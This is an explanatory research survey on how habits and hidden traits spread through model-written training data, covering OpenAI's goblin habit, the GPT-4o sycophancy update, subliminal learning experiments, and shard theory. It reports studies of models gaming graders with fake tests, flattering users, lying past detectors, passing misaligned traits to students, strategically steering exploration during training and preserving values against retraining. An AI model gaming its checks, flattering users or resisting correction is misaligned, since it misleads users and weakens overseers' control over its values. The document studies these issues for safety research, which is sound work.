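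To test whether the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, OpenAI tracked how often creature words appeared during training with and without that prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. Most mentions of goblins could still occur under the Nerdy prompt. For example, if the rates were 7.8% with it and 0.1% without it, doubling both would give 15.6% and 0.2%.

But the product figures don't fit this well. With equal relative growth, the ratio between Nerdy and the default personality would have stayed the same, but it grew about 24-fold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The two measurements may cover different prompts and stretches of training. OpenAI's tracking is good evidence that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, but it doesn't show how far the habit spread in ordinary use.

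Smaller experiments show that RL can spread a habit without reusing rollouts. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems, always with a prompt describing an expert Python programmer. The flawed grader accepted any test function the model supplied as long as it ran without an error. After training, the model combined a wrong solution with a fake test in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt. The rate was 41.8% with no system prompt and 53.6% with one that told the model not to exploit the grader.

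The same researchers also taught small models to mention goblins, this time by SFT. They had the Qwen model write answers under a Nerdy-style prompt that required a goblin, then trained models on those answers without the requirement in the prompt. When they trained with the Nerdy-style prompt, the habit hardly spread to other prompts, and the goblin rate under that prompt was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under the others. When they trained with "You are a helpful assistant" as the prompt, the habit spread widely.

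Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to a default persona that influences the model's answers under every prompt. In their account, training changes this persona if the training prompt produces internal activity similar to the default's, and has a more local effect if the activity is less similar. Across 15 training prompts and four habits, the further a prompt was from the default, the more the habit stayed confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for a Llama model.

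They also trained models on the goblin data in two stages, first with no system prompt and then with a specific one. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned a goblin, and its figures appear to average over three specific prompts.

| Training | Under the specific prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| Specific prompt | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| No system prompt, then specific prompt | 72.8 | 68.0 |

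On its own, training under the specific prompt had almost no effect outside that prompt. After the first stage, the same training raised the goblin rate outside the prompt from 46.4% to 68.0%. If something similar happened at OpenAI, reused rollouts could have put goblins into the model's default style, and later Nerdy training would have spread them further. The two mechanisms would have strengthened each other, so it would make little sense to ask what percentage of the goblins each one caused. This is a conjecture about the GPT-5 models, since the goblin experiment used SFT throughout and every answer in its training data contained a goblin.

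### GPT-5.5 and the remedies

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins as rarely as everyone else, mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds without any change to the model's weights.

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet creature words were more common in it than in GPT-5.4. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and a search of its SFT data turned up many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". This is the best evidence that reusing model outputs as training data helped spread the habit. However, OpenAI's account doesn't rule out that GPT-5.5 also trained with the Nerdy reward before OpenAI removed it, or that it started from weights that already had the habit.

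Separating the mechanisms would take at least four training runs, one for each combination of including or omitting the Nerdy reward and the reused rollouts. OpenAI reports no run without the rollouts, so the contribution of each mechanism is unknown. OpenAI also doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words. Filtering by word can also remove legitimate text, since OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. PC Gamer called this a "band aid solution". That is a fair description of the Codex instruction, but the other two changes act on the suspected causes. OpenAI gives no results from a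 model trained with both of those changes.

Zhao and colleagues tested a KL penalty on changes in the model's behaviour when it has no system prompt, a remedy that doesn't require anyone to identify the habit first. In the Qwen model trained on goblins under the "helpful assistant" prompt, the rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. In the programming experiment, the penalty cut fake tests to at most 0.2% under all four prompts and kept most of the gain in accuracy. An ordinary KL penalty, applied under the training prompt, also stopped the fake tests but lost most of that gain. So a change to the learning rule can limit how far a flawed reward spreads, at least in a small model.

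### A prediction from 2023

Quintin Pope had described this kind of loop three years earlier in *Supervising AIs improving AIs*, a research agenda based on work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler. Pope argued that when models help make their successors' training data, any mild bias, belief or preference could grow stronger with each generation. A writing style could also grow stronger, because a model that associates the style with good writing uses it when trying to write well, gets rewarded, and then uses it more. Pope suggested that ChatGPT 3.5's habit of writing poetry in only one style might be an early example.

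The goblin habit broadly fits the prediction, since a mild stylistic tendency grew over several releases and OpenAI found it in the next model's training data. It may have started differently. Pope's example begins with a preference the model learned in pretraining, while OpenAI attributes the habit to a reward it designed. But if a language model calculated that reward, the preference for creatures may also have come from a model.

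One case is also weak evidence for a general prediction. People investigated the goblin references because they became more frequent, and nobody has counted the mild habits that faded or stayed the same.

Pope considered training data a greater risk than training algorithms, since algorithms seemed mostly value-neutral. That distinction is hard to apply here, because the RL update at the third step of OpenAI's loop makes goblins more common in the rollouts, and some of those rollouts become training data.

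The agenda also proposed a way to find unwanted changes without knowing what to look for. Researchers would sample text from a model before and after fine-tuning, group the combined text by topic, and have another model label the groups. If 90% of a group labelled "positive statements about geese" came from the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning had probably made the model more positive about geese. In its audit, OpenAI instead started with a word that people had already noticed and searched for the reward that had encouraged it.

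Pope's method might have detected the rise in goblin mentions sooner, but only with enough text. Suppose one answer in 10,000 mentioned a goblin before GPT-5.1, and the rate then rose by 175%. In 10,000 answers from each model, the count would rise from about one to about three, which could easily be chance. In a million answers from each, it would rise from about 100 to about 275, which is very unlikely to be chance.

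### Why a shift in judgement is harder to notice

Flattery is harder to detect than the word "goblin", which is easy to search for and plainly out of place in an answer about spreadsheets. OpenAI had discovered this a year earlier. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

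In an early assessment, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. This explanation is less certain than the one for the goblins, because OpenAI made several changes at once and doesn't describe testing each one separately.

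The warning signs were also much weaker. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway. The users' approval was a poor safeguard because the new reward came from the same kind of approval.

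If a model went from endorsing 50% of users' plans to 55%, about 1,600 answers from each version would usually be enough to detect the change. The bigger obstacles in such cases are thinking to measure it and deciding which plans deserved an endorsement. If a model makes that decision, it may share the bias. Even a deliberate search for the cause can fail. Anthropic searched its training for the source of its Claude models' tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified their actions, and found no definitive root cause.

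Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest that such shifts can also spread further than the use of a word does. They trained models on 1,000 conversations in which a user correctly worked out the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant praised them. They then tested the models on users with wrong answers. Models trained under a specific prompt confirmed 67.1% of the wrong answers under that prompt and 46.1% under others, compared with a goblin rate of 0.4% under other prompts. The models may have confirmed some of that 46.1% even before training. Every user in the training data had the right answer, so checking the conversations for mistakes would have found none.

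## Traits that pass through filtered model-written data

OpenAI addressed the goblin habit partly by removing training examples that contained creature words. This works only if the words in an example show what a model will learn from it. But in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs have no apparent connection with the trait.

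### Learning to love owls from lists of numbers

In the main version of the experiment, the teacher and student models both started as GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Cloud and colleagues gave the teacher a system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) saying that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, the teacher might answer 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436. A filter removed every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), this removed 23–38% of the answers. The student trained on the rest by SFT and never saw the prompt about owls.

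After training on the teacher's numbers, the student mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, whose teacher had no such favourite, did so 12% of the time, so training on numbers alone can't explain the result. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. When the teacher was misaligned, the student gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

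*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes one hypothesis about how numbers could carry a preference for owls. A language model calculates the scores of all its tokens from the same limited set of internal components, so a change that makes "owl" more likely also makes some unrelated tokens, such as "087", more likely. If the owl prompt raised the frequency of 087 from 0.10% to 0.12%, 087 would appear about 120 times instead of 100 in 10,000 lists of ten numbers. No single list would look odd, and someone who noticed the excess would have no reason to connect it with owls.

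Researchers disagree about where in the lists the signal lies, and its location varies between models. Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across answers, which sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller model, and suggests that the signal lies in patterns within lists. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced every number with an independent random draw that matched only how often the teacher began its answers with each number. These artificial lists still produced 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million weights, but only 5–36% in the larger OLMo-1B.

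### The theorem about shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different base models. If the lists of numbers contained a coded message about owls, any capable student might learn to decode it, whatever its base model. The failures suggest that the numbers affect a student through weights it shares with the teacher.

A theorem in the same paper makes this precise. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate its central step. Teacher and student both start with weights θ₀, and learning the trait moves the teacher's weights by Δ. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output used for the student's training changes when each weight changes. Close to θ₀, the teacher's outputs have changed by JΔ. One gradient step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's then moves the student's weights by

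δ = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. Multiplying this by the teacher's own movement gives

Δ·δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs the researchers choose. It moves closer unless the trait left the teacher's outputs for those inputs unchanged. If Δ came from a gradient step on some loss, such as one that penalizes not preferring owls, the student's step also lowers that loss, to a first approximation.

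In a toy model with two weights, a and b, the score for writing a certain number is a + b and the score for liking owls is a. Training the teacher to like owls raises its a by 1, which also raises its number score by 1. The student is trained only to match that number score. The gradient is the same for a and b, so each rises by 0.5, and the student's owl score rises by half as much as the teacher's without any data about owls. In a different base model, the owl score might depend on a third weight, c, and matching the number score would then not change it.

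The learning rule matters here too. If it changes b three times as fast as a, the student matches the number score when a has risen by only 0.25. If it can't change b, a has to rise by the full 1. The data and the final fit are the same in all three cases, but the student's liking for owls rises by a quarter, a half or all of the teacher's.

The theorem covers only a single small training step, whereas real training takes many. It also doesn't cover the owl-loving GPT-4.1, which got its trait from a prompt that left its weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a teacher's prompt acts roughly like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the network's internal activity, and that training changes the student's weights so that they add this direction without the prompt.

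Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested the first gap with a small network that has ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same weights and trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It then labelled 55% of real digits correctly without ever having trained on one, compared with 10% for guessing.

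On 78% of steps, the student's gradient pointed slightly in the direction that would improve digit recognition. The average agreement was tiny, with a cosine of 0.008, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. But when the researchers removed that small component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs just as well as before. Two students with the same data and nearly the same training loss therefore differed greatly in their ability to recognize digits. This is clean evidence that the update method can determine whether a trait passes through, though removing the component requires knowing the trait in advance.

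Zhang and Chen found that students copied less of what the teacher had learned once the teacher's weights had moved far from the shared starting point. In another test, a teacher learned to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, and the student trained only on digits and the teacher's scores for them. Small convolutional networks, a standard design for images, picked up almost none of this confusion, while a narrow, fully connected network picked up about 41% of it.

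The theorem gives a sufficient condition for transfer but does not show that shared weights are necessary, and Tang and colleagues found that they aren't. They compared students of an animal-loving teacher with control students, and counted the runs in which the student's preference for the animal was higher than in any control. The last column covers only those runs, so the effect it shows is larger than typical.

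| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The strongest trait transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general use of language. Transfer therefore doesn't require shared weights in principle, but shared weights make the effect much larger. Natural text may carry traits between models more easily than numbers do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass to a different model when the teacher answers a broad range of questions.

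### Whether LoRA causes the effect

Nief and colleagues challenged the importance of subliminal learning in June 2026. As their title indicates, they argued that it results from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap method of fine-tuning. Ordinary or "full" fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is called the rank, and α sets the size of the correction. A 4,000 × 4,000 matrix has 16 million weights, but a rank-8 correction has only 64,000. A low rank lets training change the matrix in only a few directions.

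The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 10,000 lists per animal. The table shows how often the model named the teacher's animal in its answers.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 29.3% |
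| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 13.5% | 2.1% |

The effect was strongest at an intermediate rank, which varied by animal, and it disappeared under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. One wolf student trained with a prompt that began "You are ChatGPT" named wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. A tester who used only Qwen's usual prompt could have concluded that the lists were harmless.

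The weakness of the rank comparison is that every run used the same learning rate. Feng (2026) pointed out in a reply the next month, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, that low ranks need a larger one in this set-up. With the learning rate tuned for each rank, models trained at low ranks acquired the trait easily. Those trained at high ranks or with full fine-tuning also acquired it, but needed far more lists, up to a million for full fine-tuning. At high ranks, repeating lists was a poor substitute for adding new ones, since 40 passes through 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes through 25,800, despite almost eight times as much training.

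Other results suggest that LoRA is not essential. Tang and colleagues passed a trait to Pythia-160M by full fine-tuning with plain gradient steps. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained another Qwen model on 100,000 lists and found that the effect declined little at high LoRA ranks. The probability of the teacher's trait rose about 48-fold at rank 8 and 31-fold at rank 256.

By November, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) had offered a more general explanation. The researchers trained students on the same 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher. The student trained with a rank of 1 named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for the student trained with full fine-tuning. The researchers attribute the gap to regularisation, meaning anything that limits how freely a model can fit its data. A student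 of rank 256 barely acquired the trait from 10,000 lists, but acquired it strongly once they added a penalty on the size of the weight changes.

They tentatively suggest that a restricted student has to find one simple change that accounts for all the lists at once, such as loving cats, while a student with more freedom can fit the details of each list separately. More lists make separate fitting harder, which would explain why extra data help. This is plausible, but they have only preliminary evidence for it. The 87% figure is close to a worst case, because they chose each learning rate to give the strongest trait among students that still wrote coherently.

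Restricting training made the hidden trait stronger, which is surprising because a KL penalty had limited the spread of goblins in Zhao and colleagues' small models. But that penalty acted directly on the model's behaviour. A penalty on weight changes only discourages large changes, and a small change may be enough to give a student model a preference for cats.

Nief and colleagues were right that the fine-tuning method can decide the outcome, though "LoRA artifact" is too strong a description. The lists in these experiments were a fixed dataset that no student influenced, but whether the 25,800 lists produce a love of cats in a student depends on how it trains on them. With a million lists, full fine-tuning partly caught up, which fits the weaker version of Betker's claim, that the method matters less given enough data.

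### What else can pass from teacher to student

A teacher's trait may not be enough to predict what the student will learn. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (October 2026), Zhao and Zhong measured how each of 30 teacher traits changed the student's probability of giving each of 30 answers. A teacher that loved emerald could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 combinations of trait and setting, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. In 56.4%, an answer from the same group, such as another shade of the same colour, gained more. The pattern also held for the final probabilities, so it doesn't arise only because rare answers have more room to grow.

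Early in training, a family of related answers tended to rise together, and the effect became more specific later, so the result depends partly on when training stops. Zhao and Zhong could partly predict the result by measuring how the trait prompt changed the teacher's internal activity and adding that change to an untrained student. Their predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.35 to 0.81. This method requires the teacher's prompt and the student's weights, so someone who has only the lists can't use it. The study used rank-8 LoRA and a single learning rate throughout, and Feng's results suggest that other settings could change the pattern.

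Favourite colours and animals are simple traits, as Cloud and colleagues acknowledged. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of more complicated ones. One student learned from number lists to answer in French after a female name, and another learned to cheat in a chess game. In the chess case, the student matched the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest tokens at each point. Those probabilities carry far more information than the numbers alone. The French habit passed through sampled numbers, but that took 4.5 million lists.

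On-policy distillation is harder to inspect because the student writes the training text and the teacher only scores it. Tang and colleagues screened that text for animal words, but a preference for bears still passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. When the researchers also excluded animal names from the teacher's scores, the effect shrank sharply, though it did not vanish when the student and teacher shared a base model. Most of the signal was therefore about animals, but it was in the teacher's probabilities rather than the text.

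Testing the student, like reading its data, can miss a trait. In one of Feng's full fine-tuning runs, the student never answered "cat" during the first thousand steps or so, even though the probability of that answer was already rising smoothly. The model's usual sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens, so the trait did not appear in its answers until that probability passed a threshold. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in every task tested, including eight new ones, and presents a method that detected and prevented it without harming task performance.

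### Training on honest answers and getting more cheating

The lists contained nothing about owls. In another 2025 experiment, the data were openly related to the behaviour that researchers wanted to avoid. A filter had removed every instance of that behaviour, but the model still learned it.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. Correct code fails the wrong test, so the model can pass it only by gaming it, which means writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the wrong output. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to game them, and an AI judge found that 28% of its answers did so. The researchers then sampled ten answers per problem, kept honest ones, and filtered out any gaming that remained. They removed the system prompt before training.

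After training on these honest answers, GPT-4o-mini gamed the tests more often than before on new problems of the same kind. The rate was nearly as high as after ordinary training on answers that all gamed the tests. Gaming fell when the encouraging prompt stayed in place during training. The answers were honest in both versions, so the difference came from the prompt.

The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before its code. In half of the training examples, the model mentioned the test cases. It stated an intention to pass them in 32% of examples and identified one as wrong in 20%. In one example, where the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, the model considered working around the incorrect test, but decided to "initially implement the correct logic first" and wrote correct code. The filter checked only the code, but SFT trains on every token, including the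 reasoning.

Training on honest examples could increase gaming. Suppose, for illustration, that the model thinks about passing the tests in 10% of its answers under a neutral prompt and games them in 40% of those cases, so it games the tests 4% of the time. Half of the training examples contain such thoughts, but none go on to game the tests. Training might therefore raise the share of answers with such thoughts to 50%, while lowering the share of those that game the tests only to 20%. The model would then game the tests 10% of the time. A model that fitted the examples exactly would never game a test, so the increase depends on how the model generalises from an imperfect fit as well as on what the examples contain.

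Critics found the result less surprising given how many of the examples contained suspicious reasoning. The researchers responded by publishing ten random examples, of which they labelled seven innocent, two suspicious and one borderline. Another critic suggested that the filter had mostly kept problems on which gaming was unnatural. On those problems, talking about the tests might be as close to gaming as the model ever came, so training would still reinforce the tendency. The researchers replied that even when the model often games a problem, ten sampled answers will usually include an honest one. If it games the problem 80% of the time, for example, the chance of this is 89%. That answers the objection about which problems survived the filter, but not the one about the reasoning. Retraining without the examples that mention tests would show how much the reasoning contributes.

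The researchers' description of their data as having "perfect labels" is therefore accurate only for the final code. Subliminal learning may have added to the effect, since GPT-4o-mini was both teacher and student and showed the largest increase. But it can't be the whole explanation, because other OpenAI models trained on the same examples also gamed tests more with the prompt swapped than without the swap. The researchers don't think this mechanism explains why today's leading models game tests.

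### Swapping the prompts in the other direction

Some of the same researchers later reversed the swap in a method they call recontextualization. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages a behaviour, then trains on them under a prompt that is neutral about that behaviour or asks for it.

In one test, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each request, and a flawed grader picked the best by crude criteria such as keywords or length. Ordinary training on the selected answers made the model exploit such criteria more. With recontextualization, the model exploited them less than it had before training, even though the selection favoured gaming. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, gaming rose after the selection had removed all examples of it.

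Both results make sense if training moves the model from what it would have written under the training prompt towards what it wrote under the other prompt. Suppose a model lies in 20% of answers under a neutral prompt and in 5% when told to be honest, and selection by a flawed reward doubles the odds that an answer is a lie. Ordinary training, which uses answers written under the neutral prompt, raises the lying rate under that prompt from 20% towards 33%. If the answers come from the honest prompt instead, about 9.5% of the selected ones are lies, so training with the same reward lowers the rate under the neutral prompt.

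The method was less clearly successful with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a Llama model with GRPO, using a reward based on a lie detector that caught 70% of lies. At first, recontextualization seemed to make the model more honest than ordinary training. They later found that swapping prompts had pushed many probability ratios outside GRPO's limits, so many answers contributed nothing to the update. Skewing the ratios in the same way without any meaningful swap gave comparable results, which meant that some of the apparent benefit of changing the data had come from an accidental change to the learning rule.

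With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced lying and did somewhat better than recontextualization. Recontextualization can also make models slightly worse at following instructions, probably because it trains them on answers that don't do what the prompt asks. Even when the test prompt encouraged misbehaviour, recontextualized models misbehaved less than ordinarily trained ones. This is evidence against one critic's suggestion that the model might just learn that it can misbehave whenever a prompt allows it.

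### How far this applies to human-written data

People can write every word of a dataset and a model can still put a hidden trait into it, by choosing which examples to keep. Feng and colleagues studied a method that does this, called logit-linear selection. It starts with an existing collection of paired answers, one of which people preferred. A teacher model scores each pair by

w = [log π(r⁺|p, s) − log π(r⁻|p, s)] − [log π(r⁺|p) − log π(r⁻|p)]

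where p is the question, r⁺ and r⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, and s is a prompt such as "You love owls". The score is high when the owl prompt makes the teacher favour the preferred answer more strongly. In Feng's July experiments, a small OLMo model trained by DPO on the top 5% of pairs and came to mention owls more often in its stories.

The strength of this effect also depended on the learning rule. Feng and colleagues found no transfer when the penalty that keeps a DPO student close to its starting point was weak, and clear transfer when it was stronger. Their results on LoRA were less clear. In the July experiments, higher ranks transferred more of the trait, but in the November experiments, low ranks transferred more than full fine-tuning did. Text written by people can still carry a hidden trait if a model helped select the examples.

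Human text that no model has selected is much safer in this respect. Its writers share no weights with the student, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a hidden trait. A developer can also learn a good deal about what such text will teach by reading it, as the effect of adding stories about well-behaved AIs in Tice and colleagues' experiments suggests. Reading doesn't reveal everything, though. Nief and colleagues mention models that trained on old-fashioned names for birds and sometimes took on the persona of someone from the period when those names were used. The bird names don't describe a persona, but the model already associated them with a period, and the training drew on that association.

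What a dataset teaches therefore depends on the learner, the prompt and the update method, even when people wrote the data. This dependence is probably greatest when a short round of fine-tuning changes a model that already has many associations. It is probably smallest in long pretraining from random weights, where changing the optimiser made little difference to which texts a model predicted well. If Tang and colleagues' results hold for larger models, a model that starts from new random weights should pick up few hidden traits from earlier models' text in its pretraining data. A successor that starts from its predecessor's weights and trains on its predecessor's outputs is much closer to the original experiment with owls.

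## What self-generated data means for control over a model's values

Training on model-written text could give developers more control over a model's values, because they can decide what the text should contain. But it could also reduce their control, because the model's existing habits affect what it writes and therefore what it learns next.

### The case for more control

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that synthetic data would give developers more control. Developers know little about the human text they train on because there is so much of it and most of it is poor. They can design a synthetic dataset, including the order in which a model meets each topic, and in principle they can audit all of it. Millidge expected some models to train almost entirely on such data, perhaps with a little human text at the end to prepare them for the real world.

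Developers could then leave dangerous knowledge and examples of bad conduct out of the dataset. Users can often trick today's models into misbehaving because safety training leaves the underlying knowledge in place, but they couldn't extract knowledge a model never had. Developers could also add examples of good values in many situations, test how the model generalises from them, and revise the dataset. They could also give the model a slightly false picture of the world. For instance, a model trained to believe in a nonexistent software flaw might try to exploit it during a test, which would expose the model's intentions without doing harm.

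This argument works best for pretraining. In RL, an auditor would have to keep up with the model's rollouts. The GRPO run in *DeepSeekMath*, a small one by current standards, sampled about 9.2 million answers. Reading them at a minute each would take one person more than 70 years of full-time work. Another model could do the reading, but the audit would then depend on that model's judgement. Even a perfect reader could miss a trait transmitted through subliminal learning.

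Leaving out bad examples may also achieve less than Millidge hoped. When Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from the training text, their model's rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31%. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced it much more. A commenter on *Claude is now alignment pretrained* argued that a sufficiently capable model would work out reasons to behave badly even if it had never read about an AI doing so. This is speculative but plausible for behavior like avoiding shutdown, which would help an AI achieve almost any goal.

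### How early habits can shape later experience

Shard theory, a research programme on how people and RL systems form values, gives a reason to expect less control. One of its leading researchers is Quintin Pope, who predicted that mild habits could grow as models train their successors. A "shard" is a learned tendency that becomes active in particular situations.

Suppose a baby happens to get a lollipop into its mouth. The taste of sugar triggers the brain's reward system, which strengthens whatever the baby was just doing. That might include reaching for a bright red disc, and perhaps also crying. The reward system is too crude to strengthen only the behavior that mattered, so it strengthens both. In this account, a reward changes the learner, but the learner doesn't necessarily want the reward itself.

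Once the baby's tendency to reach for red discs is strengthened, it reaches for them more often, so that tendency has more chances to be rewarded and other tendencies have fewer. The same is true of a language model in RL, because a reward can only strengthen behavior that appears in a rollout.

The effect is stronger when a learner can predict how an experience would change its values. Most people know that heroin would give them intense pleasure, but they avoid it partly because it would make them want heroin more than the things they care about now, and so it never changes what they want. Someone might similarly turn down a job at a prestigious law firm for fear that it would make them more selfish. If an AI could predict the effects of its training this well, its early values might last because they would lead it to avoid experiences that would replace them.

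People don't resist every change to themselves. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Pope gave the example of a pill that makes someone better at programming in JavaScript than in Python. Most people wouldn't object to that, but they would want to remain good people. So the theory predicts resistance mainly to changes in what someone cares about.

### Whether reward eventually wins

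One objection is that enough training will override any early habit. A person can go a lifetime without trying heroin, but a model in training doesn't choose its prompts, and random sampling sometimes makes it do things it usually avoids. Suppose a model produces some highly rewarded output once in a million rollouts. A run with 100,000 rollouts has about a 10% chance of including that output, but a run with 10 million would include it about ten times. GRPO also gives rare successes more weight. If one rollout in a group of eight earns 1 and the others earn 0, the successful one gets an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1 when half the group succeeds.

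This is a good answer when the reward opposes the habit and the model keeps exploring. In that case, the heroin example shows only that early habits can delay a change. The example also doesn't show that an AI would avoid such experiences by default, or that the values it preserved would be the ones its developers wanted.

But rewards often don't oppose a habit. Suppose one model tells the truth because it values honesty, and another does so because its grader catches lies. As long as the grader catches every lie, both earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor either motive. Early training could then have a lasting effect on a model's motives even with unlimited exploration, much as the starting policy can affect which of several correct answers a model learns to give.

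A model might also influence its training deliberately, which *Exploration Hacking* (2026) defines as strategically altering its exploration during RL to affect the outcome.

### Predicting preferences from a training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how far early preferences persist in simple RL agents. Each agent learned to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a series of new mazes. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Some agents then trained on a second goal, and some mazes contained a distractor that gave no reward. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

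The researchers trained 298 agents and tested them in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects. In 100 episodes per pair, they recorded which object the agent reached first, if any. Nothing in training required an agent's choices between unfamiliar objects to be consistent. Yet among the 108 agents trained without distractors, a single score per object, fitted on some of the pairs, correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Agents trained on two goals also kept some of their preference for the first goal's colour and shape.

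Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. The agents' networks had 4.8 million weights, but the researchers' model describes each agent with just ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. An object's value is the sum of the numbers for its colour and its shape, and the agent is more likely to go to objects with higher values. Training on a goal raises its two numbers until its value reaches a target V. If all colours and shapes are equally easy to learn, each number rises by

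(V − current value of the goal) / 2

If the target is 4 and an agent's numbers all start at 0, training on red crosses raises "red" and "cross" to 2 each. Red diamonds then already have a value of 2 because they are red, so training on them raises "red" and "diamond" by only 1 each. The agent ends with 3 for red, 2 for cross and 1 for diamond. Offered a blue cross and a blue diamond, it should choose the cross about 2.7 times as often as the diamond, even though its latest training was entirely with diamonds. Training on the diamonds first would reverse that preference.

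In the full model, some features can also gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. The model has 57 settings, shared by all 298 agents. It fitted the agents' choices better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried, including one based only on the latest goal. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two.

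However, a version that ignored the order of the two stages did almost as well. The goals an agent had trained on therefore mattered much more than their order. The study also used a single type of network, one RL algorithm and one random seed per agent.

These results are good evidence that early preferences can survive later training, but little evidence about the effects of self-chosen experience. In a maze with one object, the agent can't choose which object to pursue. In the worked example, the second stage does nothing to lower the value of "cross", so the agent doesn't have to avoid anything to preserve it.

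### Text about well-behaved AIs

Developers can try to use this persistence by teaching a language model about good conduct early, often in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the training that turns the model into an assistant. Tice and colleagues found that timing made little difference. After SFT and DPO, their model made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time if documents about well-behaved AIs had appeared throughout its early training, and 15.2% if they had appeared only in a short stage at the end, which used about a tenth as much synthetic text. The researchers didn't test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning.

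OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested this on a model similar to o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

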